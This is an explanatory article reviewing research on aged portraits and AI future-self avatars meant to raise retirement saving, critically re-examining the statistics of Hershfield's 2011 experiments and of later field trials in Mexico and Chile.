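# AI avatars of a user's future self and the steering of financial and health decisions

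## Why would seeing your older self change a choice?

A 25-year-old in her first job has to decide how much of each month's pay to put into a pension. She can't spend that money this month, and she will be some 40 years older when she does. For more than fifteen years, psychologists have tried to influence decisions like hers by showing people their future selves. They first used age progression, in which software alters a photograph or 3D model of someone to show how they might look when older. A newer tool is the AI future self, a conversational AI system that speaks as an older version of the user through text, a cloned voice or an animated face. The research covers money, above all retirement saving, and health habits such as exercise. It is based on an explanation of why people neglect the distant future.

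### What a delayed payment is worth today

The pension decision is an intertemporal choice, a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. People who make such choices usually give an outcome less weight the later it arrives, a tendency known as temporal discounting. A common formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k is a number that is larger for more impatient people. The curve it draws is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic discounting.

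Suppose a 25-year-old can put $100 into a pension that grows by 4% a year after inflation. By 65 she would have about $480. If her discount rate k is 0.1 per year, that $480 is worth 480 / (1 + 0.1 × 40) = $96 to her now, slightly less than the $100 in her hand, so she spends the money. If her k is 0.05, the same $480 is worth 480 / (1 + 0.05 × 40) = $160 to her now, so she saves it.

The formula also produces a familiar kind of postponement. Suppose k is still 0.1 and she considers starting at 30 instead, when a $100 contribution would grow to about $395 by 65. To her at 25, spending $100 at 30 is worth $67 and having $395 at 65 is worth $79, so she sincerely plans to save. When she reaches 30, spending the $100 immediately is worth the full $100, while the $395 is 35 years away and worth $88, so she spends the money. Under exponential discounting, the older model in economics, every extra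 year of delay cuts the value by the same percentage, so this reversal cannot happen.

Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011), in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, say that behavioural research favours hyperbolic discounting in certain situations. The main alternative is the quasi-hyperbolic model, which applies a single extra penalty to anything delayed and discounts exponentially from there. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies of this model and describe it as the dominant account of self-control failures in behavioural economics.

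One remedy for the reversal is to have the worker commit at 25, while she still wants to contribute, to contributions that start at 30. Another is to get people to think about what they could do with the money later. Hershfield and colleagues proposed a third, which is to change how people relate to the future self who will receive the rewards, without changing the rewards themselves.

### Parfit's argument about distant selves

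That route starts with the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that two psychological relations give people reason for special concern about their own future. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person now and the same person later, such as shared memories, intentions and character traits. Continuity is the overlapping chain of such links from one day to the next. Connectedness comes in degrees and is nearly always weaker over longer periods. Parfit claimed that it can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree. On this view, a person can rationally care less about their more distant future because the links are weaker, not because more time has passed.

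Parfit attacked the view that a rational person must care equally about every part of their future. The natural defence of this view is that all of a person's future is equally theirs. Parfit thought this was true but trivial. He pointed out that a person's children and distant cousins are all equally their relatives, yet the cousins could not demand equal shares of the inheritance.

Parfit considered great imprudence morally wrong. His example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly fifty years later. The boy does not identify with the man he will become, and regards that man much as he regards other people. Parfit wrote that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote, and their interests need to be protected."

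This argument is about what a person may reasonably care about, but psychologists used it to predict behavior. They expected people to give up more for their future self the more closely linked they feel to it, and to regard saving as handing money to a stranger if they feel no link. On this hypothesis, the 25-year-old's k depends partly on how she feels about herself at 65.

Parfit expected discounting based on weaker connection to a future self to matter little over the near future, because a person's links to themselves tomorrow are not much closer than their links to themselves next month. Hyperbolic discounting, however, is steepest over that period. Weak connection might therefore explain a neglected pension better than it explains taking $50 today over $60 next month, but laboratory tests of the hypothesis have mostly used short-term choices like the second. However, Lu and Loeckenhoff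 (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, measured felt connection and discounting in 461 American adults at distances of six months to ten years, and found that a hyperbola fitted both better than a straight line or an exponential curve did. This suggests that felt connection also falls fastest early on, though six months is still much longer than the delays in most laboratory tasks.

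### Measuring the link

Psychologists use the term "future self-continuity" for how strongly a person feels linked to their future self. Researchers usually measure it with seven pairs of circles, in which one circle stands for the present self and the other for the self in ten years. The pairs range from not touching to overlapping almost completely. People pick the pair that best shows how similar they feel to that future self, then pick again for how connected they feel. Researchers adapted the circles from a scale of closeness between two people, so the measure is based on the idea that the future self is someone else.

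Later work divides the concept into three parts: vividness (how clearly one pictures the future self), connectedness (how linked or similar one feels to it, a looser sense than Parfit's) and valence (how positively one feels about it). A person with chronic pain, for example, can feel strongly connected to a future they dread. Bixter, McMichael and colleagues (2020) tested this division on three samples of first-year undergraduates in *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification*. The parts were correlated but formed separate factors, and they differed in which outcomes they predicted. The team also objected to the word "continuity" because in Parfit's sense it describes a whole chain of selves, while the questionnaires ask about one particular future self.

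An aged portrait most directly affects how vividly people picture their future selves. But most of the evidence linking the future self to saving comes from the circles or similar questions, which measure how connected people feel to that self. Expecting a portrait to raise saving therefore assumes that picturing the future self more vividly makes people feel more connected to it.

### What the 2009 studies found

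*Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues, 2009) introduced the circles in three studies. (Hal Ersner-Hershfield later published as Hal Hershfield.) In the first, 65 Stanford undergraduates filled in the measure and at least a week later made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Students who had felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often (r = .42), and the two measures shared about 18% of their variation. The correlation for feeling connected was lower, at .30, and neither liking the future self nor caring about it predicted the choices reliably. Only similarity survived a correction for testing four items at once, and the team used that item alone from then on. This was reasonable, but it means the concept came to be defined by the question that performed best in a small sample.

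In the second study, 40 people from the Stanford community knew that the experimenters would pick one of their decisions at random and pay out 18% of the chosen sum, on the later date if they had chosen to wait. The correlation with similarity was .30, which is borderline statistically significant in a group of 40.

In the third study, conducted outside the laboratory, the team asked 155 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 20 to 86, to report their assets, counting home equity, bank accounts, investments and belongings. Similarity to the future self correlated with assets at r = .34. Older people tend to have more assets and to feel more similar to their future selves, and once the researchers controlled for age the correlation fell to .23, or about 5% of the variation. Controlling for education as well barely changed it. Similarity showed no link with debt (r = .08). That is odd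 if feeling close to the future self makes people generally prudent, because the future self also has to repay the loans.

A study from the same year used brain imaging to try to go beyond self-report. *Saving for the future self* (Ersner-Hershfield, Wimmer and Knutson, 2009) focused on the rostral anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain that earlier studies had found to respond differently to judgements about oneself and about others. People in the scanner judged whether trait words applied to themselves now, themselves in ten years, another person now and another person in ten years (Ersner-Hershfield, 2010, *Federal Reserve Forum on Consumer Research & Testing*). On average, activity for the future self resembled activity for another person. The people whose activity differed most between present and future self also discounted future rewards most steeply when they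 made money choices in a later session.

This striking result comes from only 18 Stanford students, according to White Coat Investor's *Saving for Your Future Stranger*, a personal-finance article. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach roughly .47 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect only large effects and tends to exaggerate the ones it finds. Similar activity in one brain region also does not show that people treat their future selves as strangers. Bixter and colleagues point to later experiments in which people generally allocated more to their future selves than to others.

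A much larger sample also showed a link with savings, though a modest one. Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025), in *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, used a 2016 US government survey of 6,394 adults, who rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected to be the same person in five years. Higher scores went with higher savings. Adjusting for income, age, education and several financial habits and skills cut the coefficient to a quarter of its original size. After that adjustment, people who scored one standard deviation (about 33 points) above the mean were 3.4 percentage points more likely than those at the mean to have more than $1,000 saved. Average scores rose from 55 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 83 among those over 75. Our pension saver is therefore in one of the age groups that feel least continuity, although a 25-year-old who expects to change a good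 deal may be right.

None of these studies shows that strengthening people's sense of continuity with their future self would make them save more. Having savings could instead strengthen the sense of continuity. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues suggested that people who expect to be comfortable in ten years may prefer to identify with that comfortable person, and the 2016 survey data cannot rule this out either. A third factor could also produce both. A steady job, for example, makes it easier to save and to picture the next decade. And even if a lifelong sense of connection does lead people to save, a few minutes with a portrait may not create the same connection. To establish cause, researchers need to change how people see their future self in an experiment and then measure what they do with money.

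### Why a picture might do more than imagination

Hershfield's team began such experiments with aged portraits and avatars, and published them in 2011. Anyone can imagine being old, so the team first had to explain why a portrait should be needed. They suspected several reasons. People may seldom choose to imagine their future selves, or may picture themselves in ten years rather than at retirement age. They may think about the future in statements ("I will have enough money to leave to my children") without images, and vivid images are thought to influence preferences strongly. An imagined older self is also vague, because a life could go in many directions, whereas a rendering is definite. People who doubt their own ability to picture the future may see a computer's forecast as more authoritative. Finally, imagining from a picture takes less effort than imagining from nothing.

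The team illustrated how vividness can affect behaviour with the economist George Loewenstein's observation that lung specialists smoke less than other doctors, perhaps because they see blackened lungs every day. The example is only suggestive, since people who choose to specialise in lungs may already have been less inclined to smoke.

The portrait's definiteness and authority can also mislead people. For the first 2011 experiment, the team applied the same ageing settings to every participant's photograph, and an artist turned the hair grey by hand. A portrait made this way contains almost no information about how that person will age, and none about whether they will be short of money. People who treat it as a forecast trust it more than the method warrants. Whoever makes the portrait also decides how old, healthy and contented the face looks, and can pick the version most likely to produce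 a given decision.

Steering means designing an interaction so that people choose an option the designer has picked, such as when a pension provider shows customers their aged faces to raise contributions. The steering is covert when the user does not know about the influence, its aim or its sponsor.

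## What did Hershfield's 2011 experiments find?

In all four experiments that Hershfield and colleagues published in 2011, people who saw an aged version of their own face favoured the future more in their choices, on average, than people who saw some other face. The groups were small, with 149 people in total included in the analysis, and nearly all the money was imaginary. The team described the results as preliminary.

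### Study 1: a minute in front of a virtual mirror

Fifty students with an average age of 20 took part in the first experiment for course credit or $10. Software built a 3D avatar from photographs of each student's face and, for half of the students, aged it to about 70. Each student put on a virtual reality headset and stood in a virtual copy of the laboratory room, where a mirror showed the avatar copying their movements. The experimenter asked them to tilt and nod their head in front of the mirror, and everyone saw the face for 60 to 75 seconds. They then turned round and answered a few personal questions from a member of the research team, who also appeared as an avatar. The questions were meant to make students identify more closely with their own avatar.

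After taking off the headset, the students imagined unexpectedly receiving $1,000. They divided it among a present for someone special, a retirement fund, a "fun and extravagant occasion" and a checking account. Those who had seen their older selves put an average of $172 into the retirement fund, compared with $80 for those who had seen their present selves.

That is more than double, but individual answers varied widely. The standard deviations were $214 and $130, both larger than the averages. Since nobody could give less than zero, many students must have given little or nothing while a few gave a lot, so the averages depend heavily on those few. Hershfield and colleagues did not report how students divided the rest of the money. The extra $92 may have come from the party or from the checking account, so it doesn't necessarily mean that students chose to spend less.

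The reported p-value was .035. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the aged face made no difference, and researchers conventionally look for one below .05. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, gives about .07. The team had predicted the direction, but an aged face could plausibly discourage saving, and they reported two-tailed results for the comparisons in their later experiments. The 95% interval around the $92 difference runs from about -$9 to $193, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

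The study also had low power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true difference equalled the observed one, a two-tailed test with 25 students per group would detect it only about 43% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% would have taken about 60 students per group.

Stanford FSI's *Connecting to the Future Self*, a project page on the same experiment, confirms the groups of 25 but gives the averages as $178.10 and $73.90. Both pairs of figures have the same midpoint, $126, so the discrepancy may come from a statistical adjustment rather than different data, though neither source explains it. The discrepancy matters because the result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance. With the same spread of answers, the larger gap would have a two-tailed p of about .04.

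The team had a fair answer to the objection that a wrinkled face simply makes students gloomy, so a party appeals to them less. They asked students to rate 15 emotions on a seven-point scale. Negative emotions averaged 2.52 in the aged-face group and 2.62 in the other, and the difference in retirement money remained when the team controlled for them (one-tailed p = .04). They also cited research in which sadness made people spend more. People other than these students may react differently. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, showed 203 Hong Kong workers, with an average age of 41, either aged or current photographs of themselves. The aged photographs produced more negative emotions towards the future self, and people who felt those emotions felt less close to it.

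### Study 2: your own old face or a stranger's

The students in the first experiment answered a question about a retirement fund almost immediately after seeing an aged avatar. Some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped for and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Informal interviews afterwards suggested they hadn't, but the team wanted a proper test. They also wanted to know whether any reminder of old age would have the same effect. This was a reasonable concern. In *Future self-relevance and saving for retirement*, Marques, Mariano and colleagues (2018) later described reminders of ageing as a promising way to interest young adults in saving, though they expected them to work only on people who were also thinking about their own future.

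Twenty-one students took part. Some saw their own aged avatar in the virtual mirror, and the others saw the aged avatar of another student of the same sex and race. Everyone then spent three minutes describing how they resembled the person in the mirror.

To hide the purpose, the team staged an early finish. The students expected an hour's work for $10, but after about 45 minutes the computer announced that the session was over. The experimenter pretended to be surprised and told them that they could earn the rest of their pay by filling in a survey for other researchers in the laboratory. Students picked one of three surveys, all of which led to the same questions:

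- **Short-term choices.** Students made 21 choices between $15 to $83 now and $30 to $85 in 10 to 75 days. The experimenters paid out a third of one choice, picked at random, on the date the student had chosen. Someone who had preferred $30 in 27 days, for example, would get $10 in 27 days.
- **Long-term choices.** Students made imaginary choices between $2,575 to $25,840 now and $76,965 to $98,191 in 35 to 40 years.
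- **Lifetime spending.** Students chose one of six ways to spread their spending over their lives. At one end was $2,950 a month while working and $1,900 in retirement, and at the other $2,600 and $3,600.

Students who had seen their own aged faces favoured the future more on all three measures. Hershfield and colleagues put the answers on a common scale and analysed them together, which gave p = .056, just short of the usual .05 threshold. They did not report separate tests, but their averages imply groups of 10 and 11. With groups of that size, the averages and standard deviations give p-values of roughly .12 for the short-term choices and .24 for each of the other two measures. The short-term choices, the only ones in the paper that involved real money, do not show a reliable effect on their own.

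The long-term choices also differ from an ordinary pension decision in how much people gain by waiting. The 25-year-old's pension money grew nearly fivefold over 40 years. In the experiment, the later sum ranged from under four times to more than thirty times the immediate one. A student who waits for thirty times the money may still not save at ordinary returns.

The cover story was a good answer to the demand objection, and the stranger's face to the ageing objection, but both answers rely on 21 people and a borderline result. Students who saw their own older face also spent three minutes listing aloud what they had in common with their future self, which is an exercise in future self-continuity even without a picture. So the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the face from the effect of talking about their future self.

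### Study 3a: a face that smiles when you save

For the third experiment, the team replaced the virual reality equipment with an online tool because few employers could afford the equipment. They had previously tried to avoid pressuring participants, but they designed this experiment to persuade, giving the faces emotions to "intentionally exert a demand or 'nudge'".

The team photographed 42 students looking happy, sad and neutral. For half of them, software aged the photographs to about 65. It then blended each student's three pictures into 11 expressions, from sadness to happiness. Three to four weeks later the students received a link to a web page with a slider for choosing how much of their pay to put into a pension, from 0% to 10%. The page did not show that percentage. At the left end it showed current income, as a share of salary, and at the right end retirement income, as a share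 of pay in the last year of work. Both figures changed as the mouse moved along the slider, and so did the face:

- In the future-self group, the student's aged face grew happier as saving rose and sadder as it fell.
- In the comparison group, the student's present face did the opposite. It grew sadder as saving rose, because current income was falling.

The income figures came from a financial model of a typical student at the university, who would start work at 23, retire at 68 and earn $64,000 a year by age 40. In the model, an employer added 50 cents to every dollar saved, up to 6% of salary, and savings grew by 2.5% a year after inflation. The team argued that people could make a prudent decision from these figures alone, so any further effect of the face would be a conservative estimate of its persuasive power.

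Students shown the aged face chose to save 6.76% of their pay on average, against 5.20% for those shown the present face (p = .023). On a salary of $64,000, the difference of 1.56 percentage points is about $1,000 a year. The effect did not vary detectably with the students' sense of their social status or how stable they expected their income to be, although a sample of this size could reveal only very large differences in the effect.

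The aged face smiled when participants chose to save more, while the present face frowned, so some of the 1.56-point gap may come from the present face discouraging saving. If the present face lowered saving by as much as the aged face raised it, the aged face would account for only 0.78 points. Nobody used the slider without a face, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The team also excluded two students from the future-self group as outliers, but did not report how much they had chosen to save. Since the slider stopped at 10% and the rest of the group averaged 6.76%, their choices were more likely to have been unusually low than unusually high. If both had chosen 2%, including them would reduce the gap to about 1.1 points and raise the p-value to about .12. If their choices were unusually high, excluding them made the published gap smaller.

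The emotional slider is an early, simple example of steering with a future self. Its designers decided which expression went with which amount. The face was neutral at the middle of the slider, or about 5% of pay saved, and looked sad at anything much lower. That neutral point did not depend on the individual student's needs. A provider that wanted higher contributions could move it to 8%, and a lender could make the same face smile when a user chose to take out a loan.

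The students knew how the face would behave, because they had to answer a question about the slider correctly before they could use it. But the instructions described the image only as a way "to clarify" how the slider affected their income, when its designers also wanted it to change the decision.

### Study 3b: the same slider with a neutral face

Students in the slider experiment may simply have moved the slider towards whichever face was smiling, so the team repeated the experiment with faces that kept a neutral expression throughout. They recruited American adults aged 18 to 35 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $11. Of 56 people who sent in usable photographs, 40 completed the experiment. One person in each group failed a comprehension question, which left 18 with the aged face and 20 with the present face.

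The aged-face group chose to save 6.17% of pay and the present-face group 4.41% (p = .029). This is the easiest of the slider results to interpret, because the present face no longer frowned at saving. The gap of 1.76 percentage points was slightly larger than the gap with emotional faces, so the smiles and frowns may have added nothing, although the two experiments used different kinds of people and are too small for a close comparison.

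The income figures suited these participants less well because they were still based on a 22-year-old student at the original university, while the participants averaged 26 and could be as old as 35. The mismatch affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it made the exercise less like a real pension decision.

This was also the only one of the four experiments to measure future self-continuity. Participants chose from the seven pairs of circles, and those shown the aged face averaged 4.39, against 3.25 for the others (p = .057). The team then ran a mediation test to check whether continuity could explain the face's effect on saving. When they predicted saving from the face and the continuity score together, continuity was still a significant predictor (p = .017), but the face no longer was (p = .134). Using a second method, which repeatedly resamples the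 data, they estimated the part of the effect that runs through continuity at between 0.08 and 1.57 percentage points of pay.

Hershfield and colleagues took this as evidence that the portrait works by strengthening continuity. But the effect didn't disappear when it lost significance. In their regression, the standardised coefficient for the face was .235 with continuity in the model, and their other figures imply about .355 without it. Continuity thus accounts for about a third of the effect, or 0.6 of the 1.76 points, and the other two-thirds is unexplained in the data.

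Even that third is uncertain. The team randomly assigned the faces but not the feelings of continuity, so another factor, such as a habit of planning ahead, could explain both continuity and saving. Participants also used the circles to rate their continuity with themselves in ten years, when the average participant would be 36, whereas the portrait showed someone of about 65. Nobody measured how vividly participants pictured that older self.

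The team offered other explanations. An aged face might make people realise that their future self will feel things as strongly as they do now. It might also just make retirement planning more entertaining, in which case a game with no older self could work equally well.

### How much can the numbers bear?

The table shows the four main results. The 95% intervals are calculated from the averages, standard deviations and test results in the paper. The Study 2 scores are averages over the three tasks, in standard deviations.

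| Study | People analysed | Comparison face | Aged own face | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Own, present | $172 | $80 | $92 (-9 to 193) | .07 |
| 2 | 21 | Stranger's, aged | 0.30 | -0.27 | 0.58 (-0.02 to 1.17) | .056 |
| 3a | 40 | Own, present, emotional | 6.76% | 5.20% | 1.56 points (0.24 to 2.88) | .023 |
| 3b | 38 | Own, present, neutral | 6.17% | 4.41% | 1.76 points (0.20 to 3.32) | .029 |

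All four differences point the same way, and together they are much stronger evidence than any one of them. If aged faces had no effect, results this strong would occur about once in 20,000 tries, according to Stouffer's method, a standard way of combining p-values. But that figure assumes that the team chose every analysis in advance and published all its experiments, including any that were unsuccessful. Hershfield and colleagues reported no preregistered outcomes, which was normal in 2011. They used a one-tailed test in one experiment and excluded outliers in another, and with p-values this close to .05, such decisions can change whether a result is statistically significant.

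The size of the effect is even less certain than its existence. Because there were so few participants and their answers varied so much, a gap had to exceed about 1.3 points in Study 3a and 1.6 points in Study 3b to be statistically significant. The published gaps are therefore more likely to be too large than too small, as with the brain-imaging study of 18 students.

The team planned two larger follow-up studies. Stanford FSI describes a plan to recruit 160 adults aged 18 to 25 from the San Francisco Bay Area, with equal numbers of blue-collar and white-collar workers, and predicts that those who saw their older selves would put more into both hypothetical and actual retirement accounts. The slider experiments published in 2011 involved 42 students and 40 online participants and did not use actual accounts.

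A larger sample would not fix another weakness, which is that every participant in every experiment saw a face. In three of the four experiments, the comparison group saw their own present face, and looking at one's 20-year-old face for a minute may draw attention to what one would enjoy now. The aged face may have raised saving, the present face may have lowered it, or both. This matters to a pension provider because its customers normally see no face at all. *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, a later field experiment with 415 customers of an investment firm, did include a group with no reference to the future self.

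### The limits the team stated

Participants made their choices while or shortly after encountering their older self, so the results don't show how long any effect lasts. The team replied that the moment of decision matters most, because employees usually set their pension contribution once and rarely revisit it. That is reasonable for pensions, but it doesn't help with exercise or monthly budgeting, where people have to make the same choice repeatedly.

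The participants were also young. The team chose them because early savings have the longest time to grow, and said it was unclear whether older people would respond as strongly. Later researchers have tested both duration and age.

The most serious of these limits is that the money was hypothetical. Participants in the slider experiments received the same voucher or payment whatever they chose, so a generous pension contribution cost them nothing. Hershfield and colleagues cited earlier research in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards in similar ways, and *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports the same from laboratory, field and online data. This supports using imaginary sums to measure patience, but it does not show that a portrait changes real decisions as much as imaginary ones. When the money is imaginary, someone can choose to save more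 to please the experimenter, or out of brief sympathy for the old face on the screen, without having less to spend.

Hershfield described the results less carefully on the website of New York University's business school than in the paper, writing that once Americans see how they will look at retirement age, "they can't save fast enough". The UK's Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) describes the experiments more accurately, as tests of what people would choose "in a hypothetical task". Goldstein and Hershfield, both members of the 2011 team, later wrote with Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues in *Saving for retirement* (2023) that little was known about how images of a person's future self work outside small laboratory studies. They tested the images on nearly 50,000 Mexican savers.

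The team also acknowledged that people might not need a picture, since writing a letter to their future self might work as well. They left that comparison to others. *Meeting your Future Self*, a thesis on the website of the Dutch pension research network Netspar, compared seeing an augmented-reality image of the future self with just thinking about it. People who saw the image allocated less money to the future than those who only thought about their future self.

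### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No independent team appears to have published a study that repeats any of the four experiments with the same kind of images, comparison group and choices.

The closest attempt is a conference paper, *Connecting to Your Future Self*, in which Sims, Bailenson and Carstensen (2015) randomly assigned 97 community college students to see an aged or a current avatar of themselves. The students came from more varied economic backgrounds than the original participants and were taking a course that taught financial literacy. Those who saw the aged avatar allocated more to long-term savings, but again only in hypothetical scenarios. Although this extends the finding to a group with more reason to worry about retirement, it is not an independent check, because Bailenson and Carstensen also worked on the original experiments.

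*The future is now*, a later journal article by Sims, Raposo and colleagues, describes a similar experiment with 106 students in the same kind of course. Its abstract reports that students with aged avatars gave more correct answers on a financial literacy test, chose "don't know" less often and showed interest in further workshops on investing and retirement. The abstract gives no result for how much they chose to save.

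Stockdale and Sanders (2020), in *Is future self‐relevance necessary to increase saving for retirement?*, repeated related research by Marques and colleagues, which used general reminders of the future instead of personal portraits. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records a failed attempt from 2026 to reproduce a 2015 finding by Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky. They had reported that reminding people what else their money could buy curbs spending mainly among those who feel connected to their future self. In the new data, the reminder reduced people's willingness to buy equally, however connected they felt. The attempt used no aged faces, so it did not test the 2011 results. But it weakens the case that feeling connected to one's future self affects spending, which Hershfield's team relied on to explain those results.

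## Do people put real money aside after seeing an aged photograph?

The largest test of aged portraits with real accounts took place in Mexico in August 2018 and covered 48,853 clients of one pension fund. Among clients invited to see their older face, 412 made a one-time contribution that month, compared with 355 of those who received ordinary savings reminders. The gain was small, and the researchers had not planned to test for it. Neither of the two main outcomes they had publicly registered beforehand showed an effect.

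### From a text message to a deposit

Mexican employers had to pay 6.5% of each salary into a retirement account. Robalino and colleagues, who ran the trial, note that workers who rely on these payments alone can expect a pension of less than 30% of their former pay. Yet fewer than one in 200 account holders makes a voluntary contribution in a given year. All the clients in the trial used AforeMóvil, a government app for making extra contributions.

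The team randomly assigned half of the clients to the selfie group. Over the month, each received three text messages, three app notifications and two emails inviting them to meet their future self. The invitations linked to a web page where they could take a selfie, and software aged the face by about 20 years. Below the aged portrait were the question "How much do you want to save so that he lives well?" and a link to the app's savings page. The control group received savings reminders through the same channels at the same times, with a link straight to the app.

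Most of the selfie group dropped out along the way:

| Step | People | Share of the selfie group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to receive invitations | 24,427 | 100% |
| Opened the selfie page | 11,092 | 45% |
| Took a selfie | 6,843 | 28% |
| Went on to the savings page | 2,585 | 10.5% |
| Made a one-time contribution | 412 | 1.7% |

Some of the 412 may never have looked at a portrait, since clients could also open the app on their own. Young clients showed the least interest. Those in the fund's portfolio for people aged 36 and under were about 8 percentage points less likely to reach the savings page than those in the portfolio for people over 60.

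An earlier account of the same trial gives much lower head counts. In *Using Behavioral Science to Increase Retirement Savings in Mexico*, a report for the non-profit design group ideas42, Fertig, Fishbane and Lefkowitz (2018) report that 4,438 people (18%) opened the page, 2,234 (9%) took a selfie and 683 (3%) went on to the savings page. The two accounts give the same totals for page visits, selfies and clicks, and differ only in how many people made them. Neither explains the difference.

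### Fifty-seven extra contributors

The two groups were almost the same size, so the portraits and everything that came with them produced 57 extra contributors. The share who contributed rose by 0.23 percentage points, from 1.45% to 1.69%, or about one extra contributor for every 430 people messaged. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.45 points, or from one extra contributor per several thousand people messaged to one per 220.

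Most of the selfie group never saw an aged face, so this average understates its effect on those who did. If the invitations had no effect on people who ignored them or left before taking a photograph, the 57 extra contributors among 6,843 selfie-takers represent an increase of 0.8 percentage points. With the lower 2018 count of selfie-takers, the increase would be about 2.6 points. The assumption behind both figures may be wrong, because eight messages from a pension fund can remind someone to save even if they never click.

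Robalino and colleagues preregistered as outcomes whether clients enrolled in recurring deposits, whether they made any voluntary contribution, recurring or one-time, and how much they contributed. In the control group, 13.7% made recurring contributions and 14.9% made any voluntary contribution. The selfie group's rates were 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points lower, respectively, differences well within the range of chance. In a simple comparison, the selfie group's total voluntary contributions averaged 34 pesos more per person than the control group's 187, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .09).

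Robalino and colleagues say they added one-time contributions as an outcome afterwards because they realised they had left out a simple and practically useful measure. They also warn that testing many outcomes may have inflated their chance of a significant result. The difference of 57 people has a p-value of about .04, which a standard correction for testing three outcomes would raise to about .11.

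However, the preregistered tests had little chance of detecting an effect this small. So many clients already made recurring contributions that the margin of error on "any voluntary contribution" was about 0.6 percentage points either way, more than twice the gain in one-time contributions. The data are therefore consistent with a small effect on one-time deposits or none at all. They count against a large effect on recurring deposits, which matter more for a pension because one sign-up brings in money every month. The team measured contributions only during August, so some of the 57 may have made deposits early that they would have made later anyway.

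### What the peso totals can support

Clients in the selfie group made one-time contributions worth 1,675,974 pesos, 54% more than the 1,087,422 pesos from the control group. Robalino and colleagues urge caution about these totals because they come from so few people. Their standard errors imply that individual contributions had a standard deviation of around 15,600 pesos and an average of about 3,600, so a handful of large deposits could have produced much of the difference. Spread over everyone in the group, the gain was 24 pesos each, or about US$1.20, with a 95% interval from a loss of 11 pesos to a gain of 60.

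The paper also describes the average contribution as 1,327 pesos higher in the selfie group. That figure comes from a Tobit regression, a method for data with many zeros. It estimates the effect on an underlying inclination to contribute, which can be below zero for people who gave nothing, so it is not the difference between the groups' average deposits. Dividing the totals by the number of contributors gives 3,063 pesos in the control group and 4,068 in the selfie group, a difference of 1,005. Even this difference does not show that a portrait makes the same person give more, because it compares people who chose to contribute for different reasons.

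The claim that a national version would generate 470 pesos of savings for each peso spent comes from multiplying the uncertain gain of 24 pesos by 2.2 million app users and dividing by a monthly cost of 112,785 pesos. The 95% interval for that gain gives a result anywhere from 220 pesos lost to 1,160 gained per peso spent. The 2018 report gave a ratio of 261 to 1, based on the same 24 pesos and the 879,264 users the app had then.

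The calculation also omits text messages to cut costs, although 40% of visitors to the selfie page first reached it through a text. It assumes that other clients would respond like those in the trial, whose fund had the highest rate of voluntary saving in the country, according to Fertig and colleagues. In the trial, the ageing software and web page cost 139,490 pesos to build, and the selfie group contributed 588,552 pesos more than the control group, or about four pesos for each peso spent. The extra contributions are not profit, because the money belonged to the savers and may have come from their other savings.

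### Was it the face?

The two groups' messages differed in more than the portrait. One text to the selfie group asked, "Do you want to see how you will look in old age?" The matching control text asked, "Do you want to save for retirement?" The control group got a plain reminder, while the selfie group got a puzzle, some fun with their phones, an aged face and a question about that person's welfare. Any of those four things could have led to the extra contributions. Robalino and colleagues suggest that people may simply have paid more attention to the decision to save.

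The trial tests a practical package that a fund could send out, but it cannot isolate the effect of an aged face. To help do that, one comparison group could have taken a selfie and received a portrait at their present age, or a comic filter, with the same link below it. Another could have answered the question about their older self without seeing a picture. The control group also had an easier route to the app. Their link went directly there, while the selfie group had to go through an external website and could give up at each step.

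The invitations are also an early example of steering that reveals its aim late. They named the fund as the sender but did not mention saving. Someone who clicked only out of curiosity learned the purpose when the fund's question appeared under their portrait. One version read "your future self has a message for you", though the only message was that question. It drew about 3 percentage points more clicks per invitation than the version about looks, which drew around 10% by email.

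*Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, by Edgar Kausel and colleagues in Chile, is better designed to isolate the effect of the picture. The researchers randomly divided 415 customers of an investment firm into three groups. One saw no reference to a future self, another read a text about their future self, and the third read the same text and also saw a digitally aged image of themselves. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the image to the text.

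*Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* reports that interventions that made people feel more vividly connected to their future self raised their intentions to save, but had a modest and short-lived effect on the money they actually invested. With roughly 140 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about a third of a standard deviation, so it can't settle how much a small lasting effect might be worth. But it does show that asking about intentions can be a misleading substitute for measuring deposits, which the 2011 experiments did not do.

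The American trial with 106 community college students did not measure deposits either. Students with aged avatars scored better on financial literacy, and Sims and colleagues found that greater confidence, measured by fewer "don't know" answers, statistically accounted for the difference. Since seeing an older face doesn't explain how compound interest works, the avatar may have made students more willing to work out an answer, or just more willing to guess, which also produces some correct answers. It made no difference to planning for nearer matters such as student aid and credit cards.

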